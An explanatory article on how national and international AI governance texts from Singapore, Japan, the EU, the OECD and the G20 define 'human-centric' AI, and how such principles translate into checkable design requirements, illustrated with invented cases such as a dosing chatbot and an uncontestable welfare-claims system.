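# Human-centric AI principles in national frameworks: how well-being, safety and human oversight become design requirements

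## What is a human-centric AI principle, and where did the idea come from?

A human-centric AI principle is a general statement that human interests should be a primary consideration when organisations design, build and use artificial intelligence (AI). For example, Singapore's privacy regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), publishes guidance for companies that puts people's interests, "including their well-being and safety", first. Japan, the European Union and dozens of other governments have endorsed similar wording, most of them since 2019.

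Hardly anyone objects to such a statement, but an engineer who reads it still does not know what to build. That leaves three questions. Which human interests do governments mean by "human-centric", and whose? How does a team turn the term into a system property that someone can check? And do developers build anything differently as a result?

### Principle, framework, standard, law

A principle, such as "AI should be safe", sets a goal and leaves the method open. A voluntary framework is guidance, usually from a government, that gathers principles and adds recommended practices. For example, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) turns existing principles into practices that a company can adopt, such as a method for deciding how closely a person should supervise an automated decision. Companies are not legally required to follow the framework, and PDPC warns that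 existing laws still apply to those that do. However, a company that follows it can cite its practices as evidence that it handled data accountably.

Lawyers call this kind of voluntary guidance soft law. In *Governing intelligence*, Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025) describe a spectrum from industry self-regulation through co-regulation and quasi-regulation to direct regulation. They put Singapore at quasi-regulation, where a government tries to influence conduct without creating a legal duty. They also note that Singapore's government can legislate quickly, which may give its voluntary guidance more weight than the same text would carry in a country with a slower legislature. Although the framework is voluntary, someone injured by an AI system in Singapore can still sue under contract or tort law. Employers there are also accountable for bias in their workplaces even when an AI model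 produced it, according to ETHOS's *Governing AI* (2025), an article for the country's public servants.

A technical standard is a specification from a standards body, detailed enough that a company can claim to conform to it and an outsider can dispute the claim. One example is *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. The standard includes a checklist that companies can use to support a claim of conformance. Companies follow standards by choice unless a contract or a regulator requires it.

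A binding law adds penalties, and Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues explain how this works in the EU's AI Act in *The European commitment to human-centered technology*. Legislators sorted AI systems by risk, banned a few uses and attached duties to high-risk systems such as medical devices and tools for managing staff. A company that breaks a ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its global turnover. Other breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%.

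A voluntary standard can be far more exact than a statute backed by large fines, so these four do not form a scale from vague to precise with law at the precise end. Calero Valdez and colleagues point out that the Act requires companies to give information about the accuracy and limitations of a high-risk system, but legislators did not specify how detailed the information must be or what methods can produce it.

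### From a principle to something a person can check

Suppose a company is building a chatbot that answers questions about over-the-counter medicines, and its managers adopt the principle "protect users' safety". (The case is invented.) Nobody can test that sentence as it stands, so the team has to work down from it:

1. It picks an outcome. No user should take a harmful dose because of an answer from the chatbot.
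2. It turns the outcome into tasks. A pharmacist writes 300 questions about doses, some of them misspelled and some about children, and records the maximum safe dose for each. The engineers make the chatbot ask for the patient's age before it gives any dose.
3. It fixes a check. Before each release a tester runs the 300 questions, the release stops if any answer exceeds the maximum, and the tester files a signed record of the result.

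Unlike the human-centric AI principle, "The chatbot must ask for the patient's age before it gives a dose" is a design requirement, meaning a specific property of a system, its interface or its operating procedure that someone can check.

Each step down from the principle involves a choice that the principle does not settle. Another team could start from the same principle, decide that the main danger is a user in distress never reaching a human being, and build a different product. Passing the check also does not show that the product works for its users. ISO separates verification, which is evidence that a system meets its specified requirements, from validation, which is evidence that it meets the requirements of its intended use. The chatbot would pass verification but fail validation if it answered all 300 questions correctly in the office and tired parents at three in the morning then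 read "5 ml" as five spoonfuls.

Some governments' documents follow the same order, from principles to practice. Japan's guidance for companies is the clearest example. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026) puts the "why" (basic philosophies) and the "what" (guiding principles) in the main part, and the "how" in an appendix with a checklist and worksheets. In the EU, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group that the Commission had convened, included a draft list of questions for developers, which companies and other organisations tried out from June to December 2019. The group issued the final self-assessment checklist in July 2020, about fifteen months after the guidelines, and teams that answer its questions still have to turn the principles into a working system.

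### The lifecycle, and who does what in it

Requirements attach to particular moments in a system's life. The usual map of those moments comes from the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a text adopted by an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. In the current version the AI lifecycle has seven phases:

- plan and design
- collect and process data
- build a model, or adapt an existing one
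- test, evaluate, verify and validate
- deploy
- operate and monitor
- retire

Teams often repeat these phases, and not always in order. When the OECD first adopted the text, it listed only four phases, the first of which combined planning, data and model building. The later version lists these separately and mentions adapting existing models, which is how many products are now made. In the medicine example, the question about age belongs to design and the 300 questions belong to testing. A way for users to report a bad answer belongs to operation, so a team that stopped thinking about safety at launch would never build it.

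Providers and deployers share the work of meeting these requirements. A provider develops a system or places it on the market. A deployer uses it in its own operations, as a bank does when it buys software to score loan applications. One company can be both. The names vary between countries, which causes some confusion. PDPC writes of "AI solution providers" and "organisations", while the Japanese guidelines have three roles: developer, provider and business user. In the Japanese guidelines, a "provider" is only a company that builds AI into a product or service and supplies it to others. The split matters because neither party can meet every requirement alone. For example, the provider can build a stop button, but only the deployer can make sure that somebody with the time and authority to press it is on duty.

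The results also affect people other than these two. The OECD defines stakeholders as all people and organisations involved in AI systems or affected by them, "directly or indirectly". That includes the bank's staff, its customers, the people it turns away and perhaps their families. The diagram of roles in the Japanese guidelines has a box for "non-business users", which includes people who never use the system but benefit from it or, in some cases, suffer damage. The guidelines address only businesses, so they give non-business users no tasks.

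### An older idea: human-centred design

Engineers were using a similarly named method, human-centred design, well before governments took an interest in AI. They develop interactive systems, from vending machines to banking software, by studying the people who use them. The ISO standard for this method is based on an earlier one, ISO 13407, and keeps its principles largely unchanged. The current edition dates from 2019, and ISO reviewed and confirmed it in 2025.

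The method has four activities, each with outputs that others can inspect. Designers first study the context of use, which includes the users, their goals and tasks, and the setting in which they work. They record it in profiles of user groups and descriptions of how people do the job now. From that they derive user requirements. They then produce designs, starting with rough prototypes, and evaluate them against the requirements through usability tests, field reports and surveys, revising whichever part turned out wrong. ISO's reason for the repetition is that nobody can specify an interaction completely at the start, because many needs emerge only when users can react to a possible solution.

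This is a working procedure for turning concern for people into requirements, which the government principles lack. But it focuses mainly on users, and its central measure is usability, defined as how far specified users can reach specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction.

In the bank example, the user of the scoring software is the loan officer. Designers can watch officers at work, then build and test prototypes until every officer reads the score correctly, works faster and likes the screen. The applicant whom the bank rejects never uses the system. The software can do very well on usability even if it turns down people who would have repaid, because it still helps officers process applications. A human-centric policy has to cover the applicant too. The OECD principles, for instance, call for information that lets people harmed by an AI system challenge its output.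 Testing with loan officers would not show that this information was missing.

The contrast is one of degree. ISO chose "human-centred" over "user-centred" to signal that effects on other stakeholders count, though it concedes that people use the two terms as synonyms in practice. It also tells designers to identify every relevant group, including people whom a product affects only indirectly, so a careful team that followed the standard would include rejected applicants. But the standard would give the team less help in finding out how the system treats those applicants, because the typical outputs ISO lists are things like personas, usability-test reports and user surveys, and ISO states that the standard does not cover health or safety in detail.

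### How the phrase reached governments

According to one count reported by Allen and colleagues, by 2016 the United States was the only country that had issued official documents on AI governance, and no company had issued any. By 2021 there were many dozens, and a 2023 survey found more than 200 sets of guidelines and policies from public bodies, universities, companies and civil society groups.

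The term "human-centric" entered diplomacy early in that wave. The G7 (2017), a group of seven large advanced economies, attached an annex on "Human Centric AI for Our Societies" to its ministers' declaration in Turin that September. The following June, at Charlevoix in Canada, G7 leaders committed to promoting human-centric AI and referred back to Turin.

Four documents then appeared within four months in 2019. Singapore's was first, on 23 January. IMDA's *Singapore releases Asia's first Model AI Governance Framework* (2019), a press release from the country's media and telecoms regulator, announced the first edition at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The framework built on a June 2018 discussion paper, addressed private companies, and had human-centric AI as one of its two guiding principles. Japan's document came on 29 March, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications'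 *Comparison of AI guidelines*. A government body, the Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI, wrote it for society as a whole, especially legislators and public administrators, and listed "human-centric" first among seven principles. The EU's expert group presented its guidelines on 8 April, after receiving more than 500 comments on a December 2018 draft. The OECD countries adopted their Recommendation on 22 May, and in June the leaders of the G20, a wider group that includes China and India, welcomed principles drawn from it.

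The four texts appeared within four months, and their drafters were reading each other's work and in some cases attending the same meetings. The Japanese council cited the EU group's December draft. The OECD's group of more than 50 experts met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Singapore took part in both the EU and the OECD discussions, as PDPC acknowledged in its second edition a year later. The shared vocabulary is therefore weak evidence that governments arrived separately at the same idea, or that they mean the same thing by it.

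Of the four, the OECD text has travelled furthest. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations now use the OECD definitions of an AI system and its lifecycle in their own rules and guidance. An OECD Recommendation does not bind anyone legally. It is a political commitment, with an expectation that the countries that sign up will do their best. Its five principles concern:

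- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

In 2019 the second OECD principle was titled "Human-centred values and fairness". The OECD countries renamed it when they revised the text in May 2024, but kept the phrase "human-centred values" in the paragraph below the title. Other changes were more substantial. The OECD had first asked for safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", and now asks for "capacity for human agency and oversight". The safety principle gained a clause about mechanisms, where appropriate, for people to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. A tester can check whether an override works, whereas someone would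 have had to define "capacity for human determination" before anyone could test for it.

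## How does Singapore's framework define human-centricity?

Singapore defines human-centricity in one sentence, in paragraph 2.7(b) of the second edition of the Model AI Governance Framework. PDPC published this edition in January 2020, a year after the first, and it is still the base of the country's AI guidance. IMDA has since added a framework for generative AI and, in January 2026, one for AI agents. The framework for agents builds on the 2020 edition, according to a note by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

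Singapore's framework has two guiding principles. One is that AI solutions "should be human-centric". The other is that companies that use AI to make decisions should keep the process explainable, transparent and fair.

### One sentence, clause by clause

PDPC reasons that people use AI to extend their own abilities, so the "primary considerations" in designing, developing and deploying it should be the protection of "human beings" and their interests, "including their well-being and safety".

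The framework refers to the interests of "human beings", a category that includes the loan applicant whom a bank rejects as well as the customer it accepts. PDPC's earlier *Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Personal Data* (2018) described human-centric design more narrowly, as putting "the individual customer or consumer front and centre". PDPC adopted the wider wording in the framework's first edition in 2019 but has been slower to broaden the rest of the text. In 2020 it renamed the chapter on "Customer Relationship Management" to cover all stakeholders, which now include society at large. Yet it still describes "individuals" as people who have bought an AI product or service, or to whom a company intends to supply one. A job applicant whom software screens out hardly fits that description, although one of the framework's company examples covers testing hiring software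 for bias.

PDPC names well-being and safety as interests that count, but it defines neither, and the word "including" leaves the list open. A footnote in PDPC's 2018 paper explained that harm could be physical, psychological, emotional or economic, which gave companies a fair idea of what to prevent. The 2020 edition has no such list and says that the meaning of harm depends on the context and varies between sectors. This leaves much room for interpretation. In the edition's own example, an online shop wants to automate its recommendations of food products, and the harm considered is that the recommendations might miss what shoppers feel they need. The example does not consider whether the food is good for them.

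Safety comes up repeatedly in the guidance that follows. For example, PDPC suggests testing a warehouse robot among workers in shirts of many colours, in case it has learned to avoid only people in white coats. The word "well-being" does not appear again until an annex.

The sentence covers design, development and deployment, but not the period when a system is in daily use. This gap is small, because PDPC elsewhere advises companies to monitor, review and tune their models after launch. The weight of "primary considerations" is harder to judge and depends on the rest of the document.

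### The longer list in Annex A

Annex A is a compilation of twelve ethical principles for AI. PDPC collected them from an engineers' association, a software industry group, the European Commission, the OECD and others. The sixth entry, "Human Centricity and Well-being", has seven parts:

- share the benefits of data practices fairly, and avoid practices that fall hardest on vulnerable groups
- get as much benefit as possible from data and advanced modelling
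- encourage virtues that contribute to human flourishing, dignity and autonomy
- give weight to the considered judgement of the people and communities affected, and respect their values
- cause the individual no foreseeable harm, or at least as little as possible
- let users keep control over the data and the context in which a company uses it
- make the user's overall well-being central to what the system does

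The annex's idea of human-centricity is much richer than the one in paragraph 2.7(b). It includes consulting people and considering who gains most, while a company could protect people's interests, in line with that paragraph, without doing either. The annex's parts can also conflict. A hospital might get the greatest total benefit from a model that works very well for most patients and badly for a small minority, and PDPC doesn't say which part takes precedence in such a case. Even the part about harm has an exception for "necessary circumstances, when weighed against the greater good".

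In the 2018 paper, PDPC made "do no harm" the core of the human-centric principle and credited the wording about foreseeable harm to UNICEF's humanitarian principles. When it turned the paper into a framework in 2019, it cut the principle to a single sentence and moved the wording about foreseeable harm to a glossary at the back. The part about the user's well-being was added later, as the 2019 glossary had only the other six parts.

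Annex A carries less authority than the body of the framework, which is itself voluntary. PDPC headed the annex "For Reference" in 2020 and warned that the framework does not address every principle in it. Companies may adopt the principles "where relevant and desired". However, PDPC says in paragraph 1.2 that it converted the principles compiled in the annex into practices. It does not mark which ones it converted, so readers have to compare the annex with the body.

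Some parts of the definition have matching practices in the guidance. PDPC suggests that companies assessing risks ask who is most vulnerable and how to get feedback from the people affected. It also suggests preference settings that give consumers some influence over how an AI feature behaves. The guidance has no matching practice for dignity, flourishing or the user's overall well-being.

### What the framework is for, and what it leaves out

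PDPC's two objectives for the framework are to help companies build their stakeholders' confidence in AI and to help them show that they have made reasonable efforts to follow accepted practice in data protection. In the foreword, Singapore's communications minister described a human-centric approach as one that "facilitates innovation and safeguards public trust", a description that concerns adoption as much as people. IMDA similarly said, when it announced the first edition, that the two principles would increase trust in AI and acceptance of how AI-related decisions are made.

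Zee Kin Yeong, then PDPC's deputy commissioner, told KAS, a German political foundation, that trust is key to the adoption and use of AI. Yeong said governance had to be "voluntary and light-touch for now" because companies had not worked with AI long enough for best practices to develop. Regulating too early would raise the cost of compliance and discourage companies from trying the technology.

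Trust is a good reason to protect people from harms they will notice and blame on the company, but a weaker one when the harm is invisible or falls on someone who would never have been a customer. The PDPC's 2018 paper comes close to acknowledging this when it says that companies "perceived to have caused harm" do not inspire confidence. A company that considered only perceptions could fall well short of paragraph 2.7(b).

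The guidance itself covers four areas:

- **Internal governance.** Companies give named people responsibility for AI and fit its risks into the structures they already have. For example, the payments company Mastercard has a council that reviews high-risk AI projects and checks that the effect on individuals is appropriate. Low-risk projects skip the review.
- **Human involvement.** Companies decide how closely a person should supervise a decision, mainly by asking how likely and how severe a harm would be.
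- **Operations.** Companies keep track of where their data came from, look for bias in it, and make their models explainable and robust to the extent that the risks justify.
- **Communication with stakeholders.** Companies tell people when they are using AI, explain what it does, and consider offering ways to give feedback or ask for a review of a decision.

Companies can pick the elements of the framework that are relevant to them. PDPC did not write the framework for firms that merely update their office software to a version that contains AI.

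The framework's exclusions matter more for its definition of human-centricity. In paragraph 1.2, PDPC sets aside several issues that it considers large enough for separate study, including legal liability and AI's effect on society. Its examples of the latter include employment, competition and unequal access to AI products. PDPC refers readers to a research centre at Singapore Management University for these issues.

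Leaving unemployment out of the guide can be defended on practical grounds, since a single company can do little about it and a guide that tried to cover everything would be harder to use. But losing a job to software affects a person's well-being about as directly as anything AI does, and a company does decide whether to automate the job. The exclusion also fits poorly with Annex A, which calls for AI to be "accessible to all" and for a fair distribution of benefits.

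Later in 2020, PDPC and IMDA published a separate guide to job redesign, written with a research centre at another Singapore university. Allen and colleagues say it takes a human-centric approach to work, with advice on transforming jobs and charting pathways between them, but they think it is too early to tell whether such efforts are adequate. The question has since become more pressing. *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?*, a 2025 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, cites plans by DBS, the country's largest bank, to cut about 4,000 temporary and contract roles over three years as it brings AI into its operations. The bank expected to create 1,000 AI-related jobs, but it is unclear how many of the displaced workers could do them.

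### Does "primary" mean first?

An online lender might find that sending loan offers after midnight wins it 6% more business, but that people who accept at that hour fall behind on their repayments somewhat more often. If "primary considerations" means that human interests take priority over profit, the lender has to stop the offers or change them until borrowers are no worse off. If human interests are only one factor among several, even a heavily weighted one, the lender may continue as long as the gain is large enough and the harm small enough.

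The human-centric principle arguably takes priority, because in ordinary English the primary consideration is the one that comes first. The surrounding text gives this reading some support. PDPC concedes that perfect explainability, transparency and fairness are impossible, and in 2020 it added that companies should pursue them "as far as possible". It made no such concession for the human-centric principle in either edition.

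Paragraph 2.6 is even better evidence, because PDPC treats ethical conduct there as a condition of using AI. Where the cost of using AI ethically exceeds the expected benefit, PDPC advises companies to consider a solution without AI. It does not suggest a cheaper, less ethical version of the same system.

In paragraph 3.9, however, PDPC sets out how a company should deal with a conflict between gain and harm. The company can start from its commercial objectives, such as lower costs or new product features, and weigh them against the risks of using AI, guided by its corporate values. In this procedure, PDPC does not tell the company to give human interests more weight than other considerations, or name a harm that no profit can justify. A company may even depart from its own values, provided it does so consciously and documents why.

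The framework's chapters on algorithms and on opting out treat costs in the same way as paragraph 3.9. This matters because a supporter of priority could fairly argue that paragraph 3.9, which is in the chapter on human oversight, applies only to how much supervision a system needs, within limits already set by paragraph 2.7(b). In its advice on algorithms, PDPC accepts that applying even the most essential technical measures to every algorithm may not be cost-effective. It recommends that companies find the features with the greatest impact on stakeholders, then choose the measures that will do most to build trust. When companies decide whether to let people opt out of an AI service, the degree of harm is one of several factors, which also include the cost of the alternatives and the inefficiency of running two systems.

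The 2020 revision loosened the text a little further. In the first edition, PDPC wrote that organisations "should then weigh" their objectives against the risks. In the second, it changed "should" to "can", although a highlighted box on the same page still has "should".

On balance, the weighing interpretation fits the document better. It is consistent with nearly all of the document's instructions to companies, whereas the case for priority rests on the word "primary", a missing concession and a recommendation to "consider" alternatives. The imaginary lender could record its reasons, keep sending its midnight offers and truthfully report that it had followed the framework, though Singapore's lending laws might still stop it. The word "primary" still has some effect, because a lender that never asked how the offers affected borrowers would have ignored the principle on either interpretation.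 A company that wants a stricter rule can also write one, since PDPC asks companies to draw up their own ethical principles.

In *How to address the AI Governance discussion?*, an early commentary from Singapore, Remolina and Seah (2019) praised the country's pro-business stance because it lets policymakers think in terms of costs and benefits. They saw no conflict between this stance and a framework that "puts customers first". In their account, customers who understand a product trust it and use it, and their use generates information that helps companies improve it. Both worked at the research centre to which PDPC had referred the questions it excluded, and a government research fund supported their work, so this is a friendly assessment. It also covers only people a business hopes to keep as customers.

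Because the framework is voluntary, no regulator or court has to decide what "primary" means. Allen and colleagues are more cautious than Remolina and Seah. They credit Singapore's approach with letting AI develop quickly, but doubt that voluntary compliance can secure accountability in the long run and suggest that a more enforceable structure could help keep AI in line with ethical standards. They also note that IMDA, which is designated by law as the PDPC, is both a regulator and a development agency. They think this dual role has probably helped it work with industry by consensus. It also means that the body best placed to say how far human interests outrank commercial ones has a duty to promote the digital economy.

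### Narrower and looser uses of the word

Five years after the second edition, ETHOS explained the framework to Singapore's public servants and encouraged them to apply the guidance in their own agencies. It described human-centric AI as AI that is "technically safe to use or equipped with appropriate human intervention". This description leaves out well-being and the idea that human interests come before other considerations. It adds human intervention, which the original sentence does not mention, as a means of making a system safe. Because of the "or", a technically safe system would qualify even with no person involved.

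This may be only shorthand, since the article covers the principle in a single sentence and does not amend the framework. But it is easy to see why someone would summarise the document this way. PDPC's guidance includes practices for safety and human involvement but offers officials very little to do about well-being.

Company examples in the framework use "human-centric" in other senses. The first edition of the PDPC framework includes a case study of software that estimates hospital bills before admission. The case study calls the software human-centric because it spares staff tedious calculations and gives patients peace of mind about costs, and because a person can override it. In the second edition, the pharmaceutical company MSD describes a "human-centric approach" to a chatbot that answers employees' IT questions. Its designers studied how people phrase their questions and how many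 failed answers they will tolerate, then had the chatbot pass the matter to a person after three attempts. This is what ISO calls human-centred design, and its aim is to make the chatbot easy to use.

The difference between safety and well-being matters in practice. Remolina and Seah describe a "smart home" trial in Singapore in which door sensors monitored the activities of elderly residents. Some residents disliked being seen as vulnerable and in need of help, and covered the sensors with towels. Under the ETHOS interpretation, the sensors were acceptable as long as they were safe to use. Under the wording of paragraph 2.7(b), and more clearly under the parts of Annex A about dignity and autonomy, the residents' reaction was a sign that the designers had missed something.

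## Do other governments mean the same thing by the word?

The meanings only partly overlap. Singapore, Japan and the EU all connect "human-centric" with well-being and want AI to extend human abilities. But the definition from Singapore's PDPC is about protecting people's interests, including safety. Japanese and European officials put more weight on human rights, add control over machines and a wide spread of benefits, and often deal with safety under a separate heading.

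### Japan: a kind of society, then a list for companies

Japan used "human-centric" to describe a society before using it to describe a product. The Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI wrote its 2019 principles for "Society 5.0", the government's name for a future in which AI, robots and connected devices help a wide range of people achieve well-being. The council based them on three values. Under dignity, it warned against a society that depends too much on AI, or uses AI to control behaviour in an excessive pursuit of efficiency and convenience. Under diversity and inclusion, it wanted people of different backgrounds to be able to pursue "their own well-being". Under sustainability, it hoped AI would help reduce social disparities and deal with climate change.

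The human-centric principle itself starts with a firm rule that the use of AI must not infringe fundamental human rights under the Constitution or international standards. The rest is mostly less strict. People must decide for themselves how to use AI. It is "desirable" to have education and other mechanisms that stop people from becoming over-dependent on AI or using it to manipulate others. Systems should be easy enough to use that nobody is left behind.

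Like PDPC, the council did not define well-being, but it had a better reason, since it wanted people to decide for themselves what it means. A team that took this seriously would have to ask people what they want from a system before building it.

The council left developers and businesses to draw up their own principles on the same basis. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, in *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), give companies much more to work with. Their "human-centric" principle has six parts:

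- respect people's dignity and autonomy, with particular care when AI profiles them or connects to their brains or bodies
- do not build or use AI to manipulate decisions or emotions, and guard against heavy dependence on it
- take measures against disinformation
- make AI easy to use for socially vulnerable people
- support users, for example with suitable default settings, understandable options and emergency alerts
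- examine the environmental impact of a system over its whole lifecycle

Some of these are already close to design requirements. A tester can check whether an emergency alert appears, but no test will establish that a company respects dignity. The difference shows up later in the same guidelines, where the two ministries suggest what a company might report to stakeholders about its compliance. Their examples under "human-centric" are disinformation, diversity and inclusion, user support, and sustainability, but not dignity or manipulation. The list is only illustrative, but a company that used it as a template would leave out two of the six parts, arguably the most important ones.

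The Japanese guidelines are clearer than Singapore's framework about what comes first. The ministries describe respect for human rights as the foundation for everything else, and ask businesses to treat all six parts as "preconditions" and then make AI as useful as possible. Under that wording, the lender with the midnight loan offers could not use extra sales to justify manipulation. It could still argue that sending an offer at midnight isn't manipulation, and the guidelines are voluntary.

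The newest general statement is the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025), which the government adopted on 19 December 2025 under that year's AI law. The first of its ten elements is human-centricity, which covers respect for dignity, human rights and the law, and inclusion so that everyone can benefit from AI. This element also requires a person to make the final decision on "the scope and conditions for utilizing AI".

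In the provisional English translation, this last part concerns where and on what terms an organisation uses AI, and does not require a person to approve each result. A police chief who decided to automate all parking fines would satisfy it, even if nobody looked at the individual fines.

The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters also declined to give a single definition or standard of appropriateness, reasoning that the risks of AI change with the technology and that society's tolerance for them may change too. It therefore expects each organisation to choose suitable measures based on its system's purpose and its own role in society. This is sensible insofar as a hospital and a games studio need different safeguards. But someone who thinks a company has judged badly has little to hold it to beyond the list of elements and existing law.

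Unusually, Japan's guideline also gives ordinary people tasks. Under the heading of human-centric AI, the government asks citizens to obey the law when they use AI and to learn about its ethical and safety problems. In Singapore's framework, human-centricity is something a company owes to people. The Japanese version makes more sense in light of the society envisioned in 2019, which needs citizens who can handle AI.

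### The EU: a wide idea in policy, an undefined term in law

The European Commission made "human-centric AI" the theme of its AI strategy in April 2018. It explained the idea a year later in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), on the day its expert group presented the ethics guidelines. The Commission described AI as a tool for people, meant to increase human well-being, and "not an end in itself". To be human-centric, AI should comply with the law and ethical principles, avoid unintended harm and respect fundamental rights. It should also enhance people's abilities rather than replace them, and be accessible to people with disabilities.

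The expert group also used the word more specifically. In a passage that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reproduced in its comparison of guidelines, the group wrote that people who interact with AI must keep "full and effective self-determination". It wanted "human-centric design principles" to govern how people and machines divide work, with meaningful opportunities for human choice and human oversight of the process.

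The first of the guidelines' seven requirements is that AI should support people's own choices and stay under human oversight. The other six cover safety and reliability, the handling of personal data, openness about how a system works, fair treatment of different groups, effects on society and the environment, and responsibility for the results. In its summary of the first requirement, the European Commission says that the user's overall well-being "should be central to the system's functionality". PDPC included almost the same sentence in Annex A nine months later, probably taking it from the Commission, which it lists among its sources. PDPC put the sentence under "Human Centricity and Well-being" rather than under human agency, where the Commission had it.

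The Commission's motives, like Singapore's, were partly commercial. It called ethical AI "a win-win proposition" and expected European companies to gain an advantage from a "brand of human-centric, trustworthy AI".

The word then passed into law, where its meaning is harder to determine. *Article 1* of the European Union's AI Act says the law's purpose is to improve the internal market and "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", "while ensuring a high level of protection" of health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter, including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. The law also aims to support innovation.

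The Act's long list of definitions does not include "human-centric". Legislators listed safety and rights separately, which they probably would not have needed to do if the word already covered both. They may have repeated themselves for emphasis, or they may have meant something looser, such as AI that is good for people.

Recital 6 comes closest to defining the term. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles and create no duties of their own. In the version the Council of the European Union published, legislators wrote that AI should be human-centric "as a prerequisite" and repeated the European Commission's 2019 formula about a tool for people that increases human well-being. In recital 8, the term is part of a label for Europe's policy. According to the Commission's *Recital 8* page, legislators aimed to promote "the European human-centric approach to AI" and to make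 the EU a global leader in secure and ethical AI.

Legislators could have clarified the term when they amended the Act through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but they left the sentence unchanged. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the only change to Article 1 extended the support for innovation to somewhat larger companies.

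The Act is more definite about whose interests count. Its scope includes "affected persons" in the EU, which would include a loan applicant turned down by a bank's software. Singapore's description of "individuals" leaves that applicant out. The Act excludes AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Five meanings of one word

The widest agreement on wording is the statement the G20 adopted in June 2019 (G20, 2019). It calls for AI that benefits "people and the planet", for example by augmenting human capabilities, promoting the inclusion of underrepresented groups and reducing inequality. Australia, China, India and Italy are members. Still, a joint statement is poor evidence of what each government means at home, because diplomats look for words that every member can accept.

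The texts contain at least five ideas, and a developer would have to do something different for each:

- **Protecting individuals from harm.** The developer finds out how the system could injure someone or cost them money, and reduces that risk.
- **Respecting rights and dignity.** The developer rules out some uses altogether, even if they would be profitable or popular.
- **Keeping humans in control.** The developer leaves certain decisions to people, or gives them the means to intervene.
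- **Spreading social benefit.** The developer makes sure that the gains reach people widely, including those who are usually left out.
- **Designing around users.** The developer studies the people who will operate the system and adapts it to them.

In the table, "yes" means a government or organisation attaches the idea to the word "human-centric" (or "human-centred") itself. "Elsewhere" means the idea appears in another part of the same document.

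| Text | Harm | Rights and dignity | Human control | Social benefit | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDPC, paragraph 2.7(b) | yes | elsewhere | elsewhere | elsewhere | elsewhere |
| Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI, 2019 | elsewhere | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters, 2025 | elsewhere | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The two Japanese ministries, 2026 | elsewhere | yes | partly | yes | yes |
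| European Commission, 2019 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AI Act, Article 1 and recital 6 | elsewhere | elsewhere | elsewhere | partly | elsewhere |
| OECD, "human-centred values" | elsewhere | yes | yes | elsewhere | no |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. For example, the Japanese ministries get "partly" for human control because their human-centric principle covers over-reliance on AI, but the means to control a system come under safety. The AI Act gets "elsewhere" for harm and rights because it lists both as aims separate from human-centric AI, though in the same sentence.

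Singapore and Japan are close to opposites in the first two columns. PDPC puts harm in its definition and leaves dignity to an annex, while the Japanese texts put rights and dignity under human-centricity and harm under safety or security. The Japanese ministries' safety principle covers people's lives, bodies, minds and property, so this placement doesn't mean that Japan cares less about safety. But a Singaporean company that had worked through PDPC's definition might never have considered disinformation or models that use a lot of energy, both of which the Japanese section with the same name covers.

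### A benefits system that nobody can contest

A hypothetical case shows where the meanings differ. A welfare office receives 20,000 claims for housing support a year. Its staff used to take six weeks to decide a claim and got 3% wrong, or 600 a year. New software decides every claim within a day and gets 0.5% wrong, or 100 a year, and half of those errors are refusals of people who qualify. In a survey, nine in ten claimants say they prefer the software. However, claimants cannot appeal, and no official can change a result.

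If human-centric means spreading social benefit, the system passes easily, provided the fifty wrongful refusals do not fall mainly on one disadvantaged group. It also passes if the word means designing around users, since claimants get a quick, easy and usually correct answer. The people it wrongly refuses are too few to affect the survey.

The answer is less certain for protection from harm, because it depends on whether the office counts harm in total or considers what it could still do for each person. The office now makes 500 fewer mistakes a year, which is a strong argument for the software. But some of the fifty may lose their homes, and the office could have foreseen this harm and prevented much of it by letting them ask for a review.

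The system fails under the rights meaning because a right belongs to the individual, and other satisfied claimants can't make up for one person's loss of it. The EU's Charter, for example, includes a right to an effective remedy.

Human control can differ in who has it and over what, and the difference matters. The minister who decided to automate the claims had plenty of control. The office could also have a caseworker approve every refusal, which might catch some errors, but a claimant would still have no way to object. The expert group's idea of self-determination concerns the people who interact with the system, and the software fails on that reading.

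The governments' texts therefore lead to different answers:

- **Rejected.** In its 2019 text the European Commission calls for accessible ways to get redress when a system has an unjust effect. The OECD wants people harmed by AI to have the information they need to challenge its output. The system also fails under Article 1 of the AI Act, but only because legislators mention Charter rights there. The formula about a tool that increases well-being would let it through.
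- **Unclear.** All three Japanese texts require respect for human rights, so the answer depends on whether those rights include an appeal against a welfare decision. The Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI gives a further reason for doubt with its warning about efficiency and convenience. The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters tells government bodies to keep the basis of their decisions "as clear as possible", which would give a claimant reasons but not a second look. The two ministries suggest that organisations accept comments on incorrect output "as necessary".
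- **Probably accepted.** PDPC's main sentence asks for the protection of people's interests, and the office can point to faster payments and fewer mistakes. PDPC does suggest elsewhere that companies consider offering a review, but a company can consider this and decide against it.

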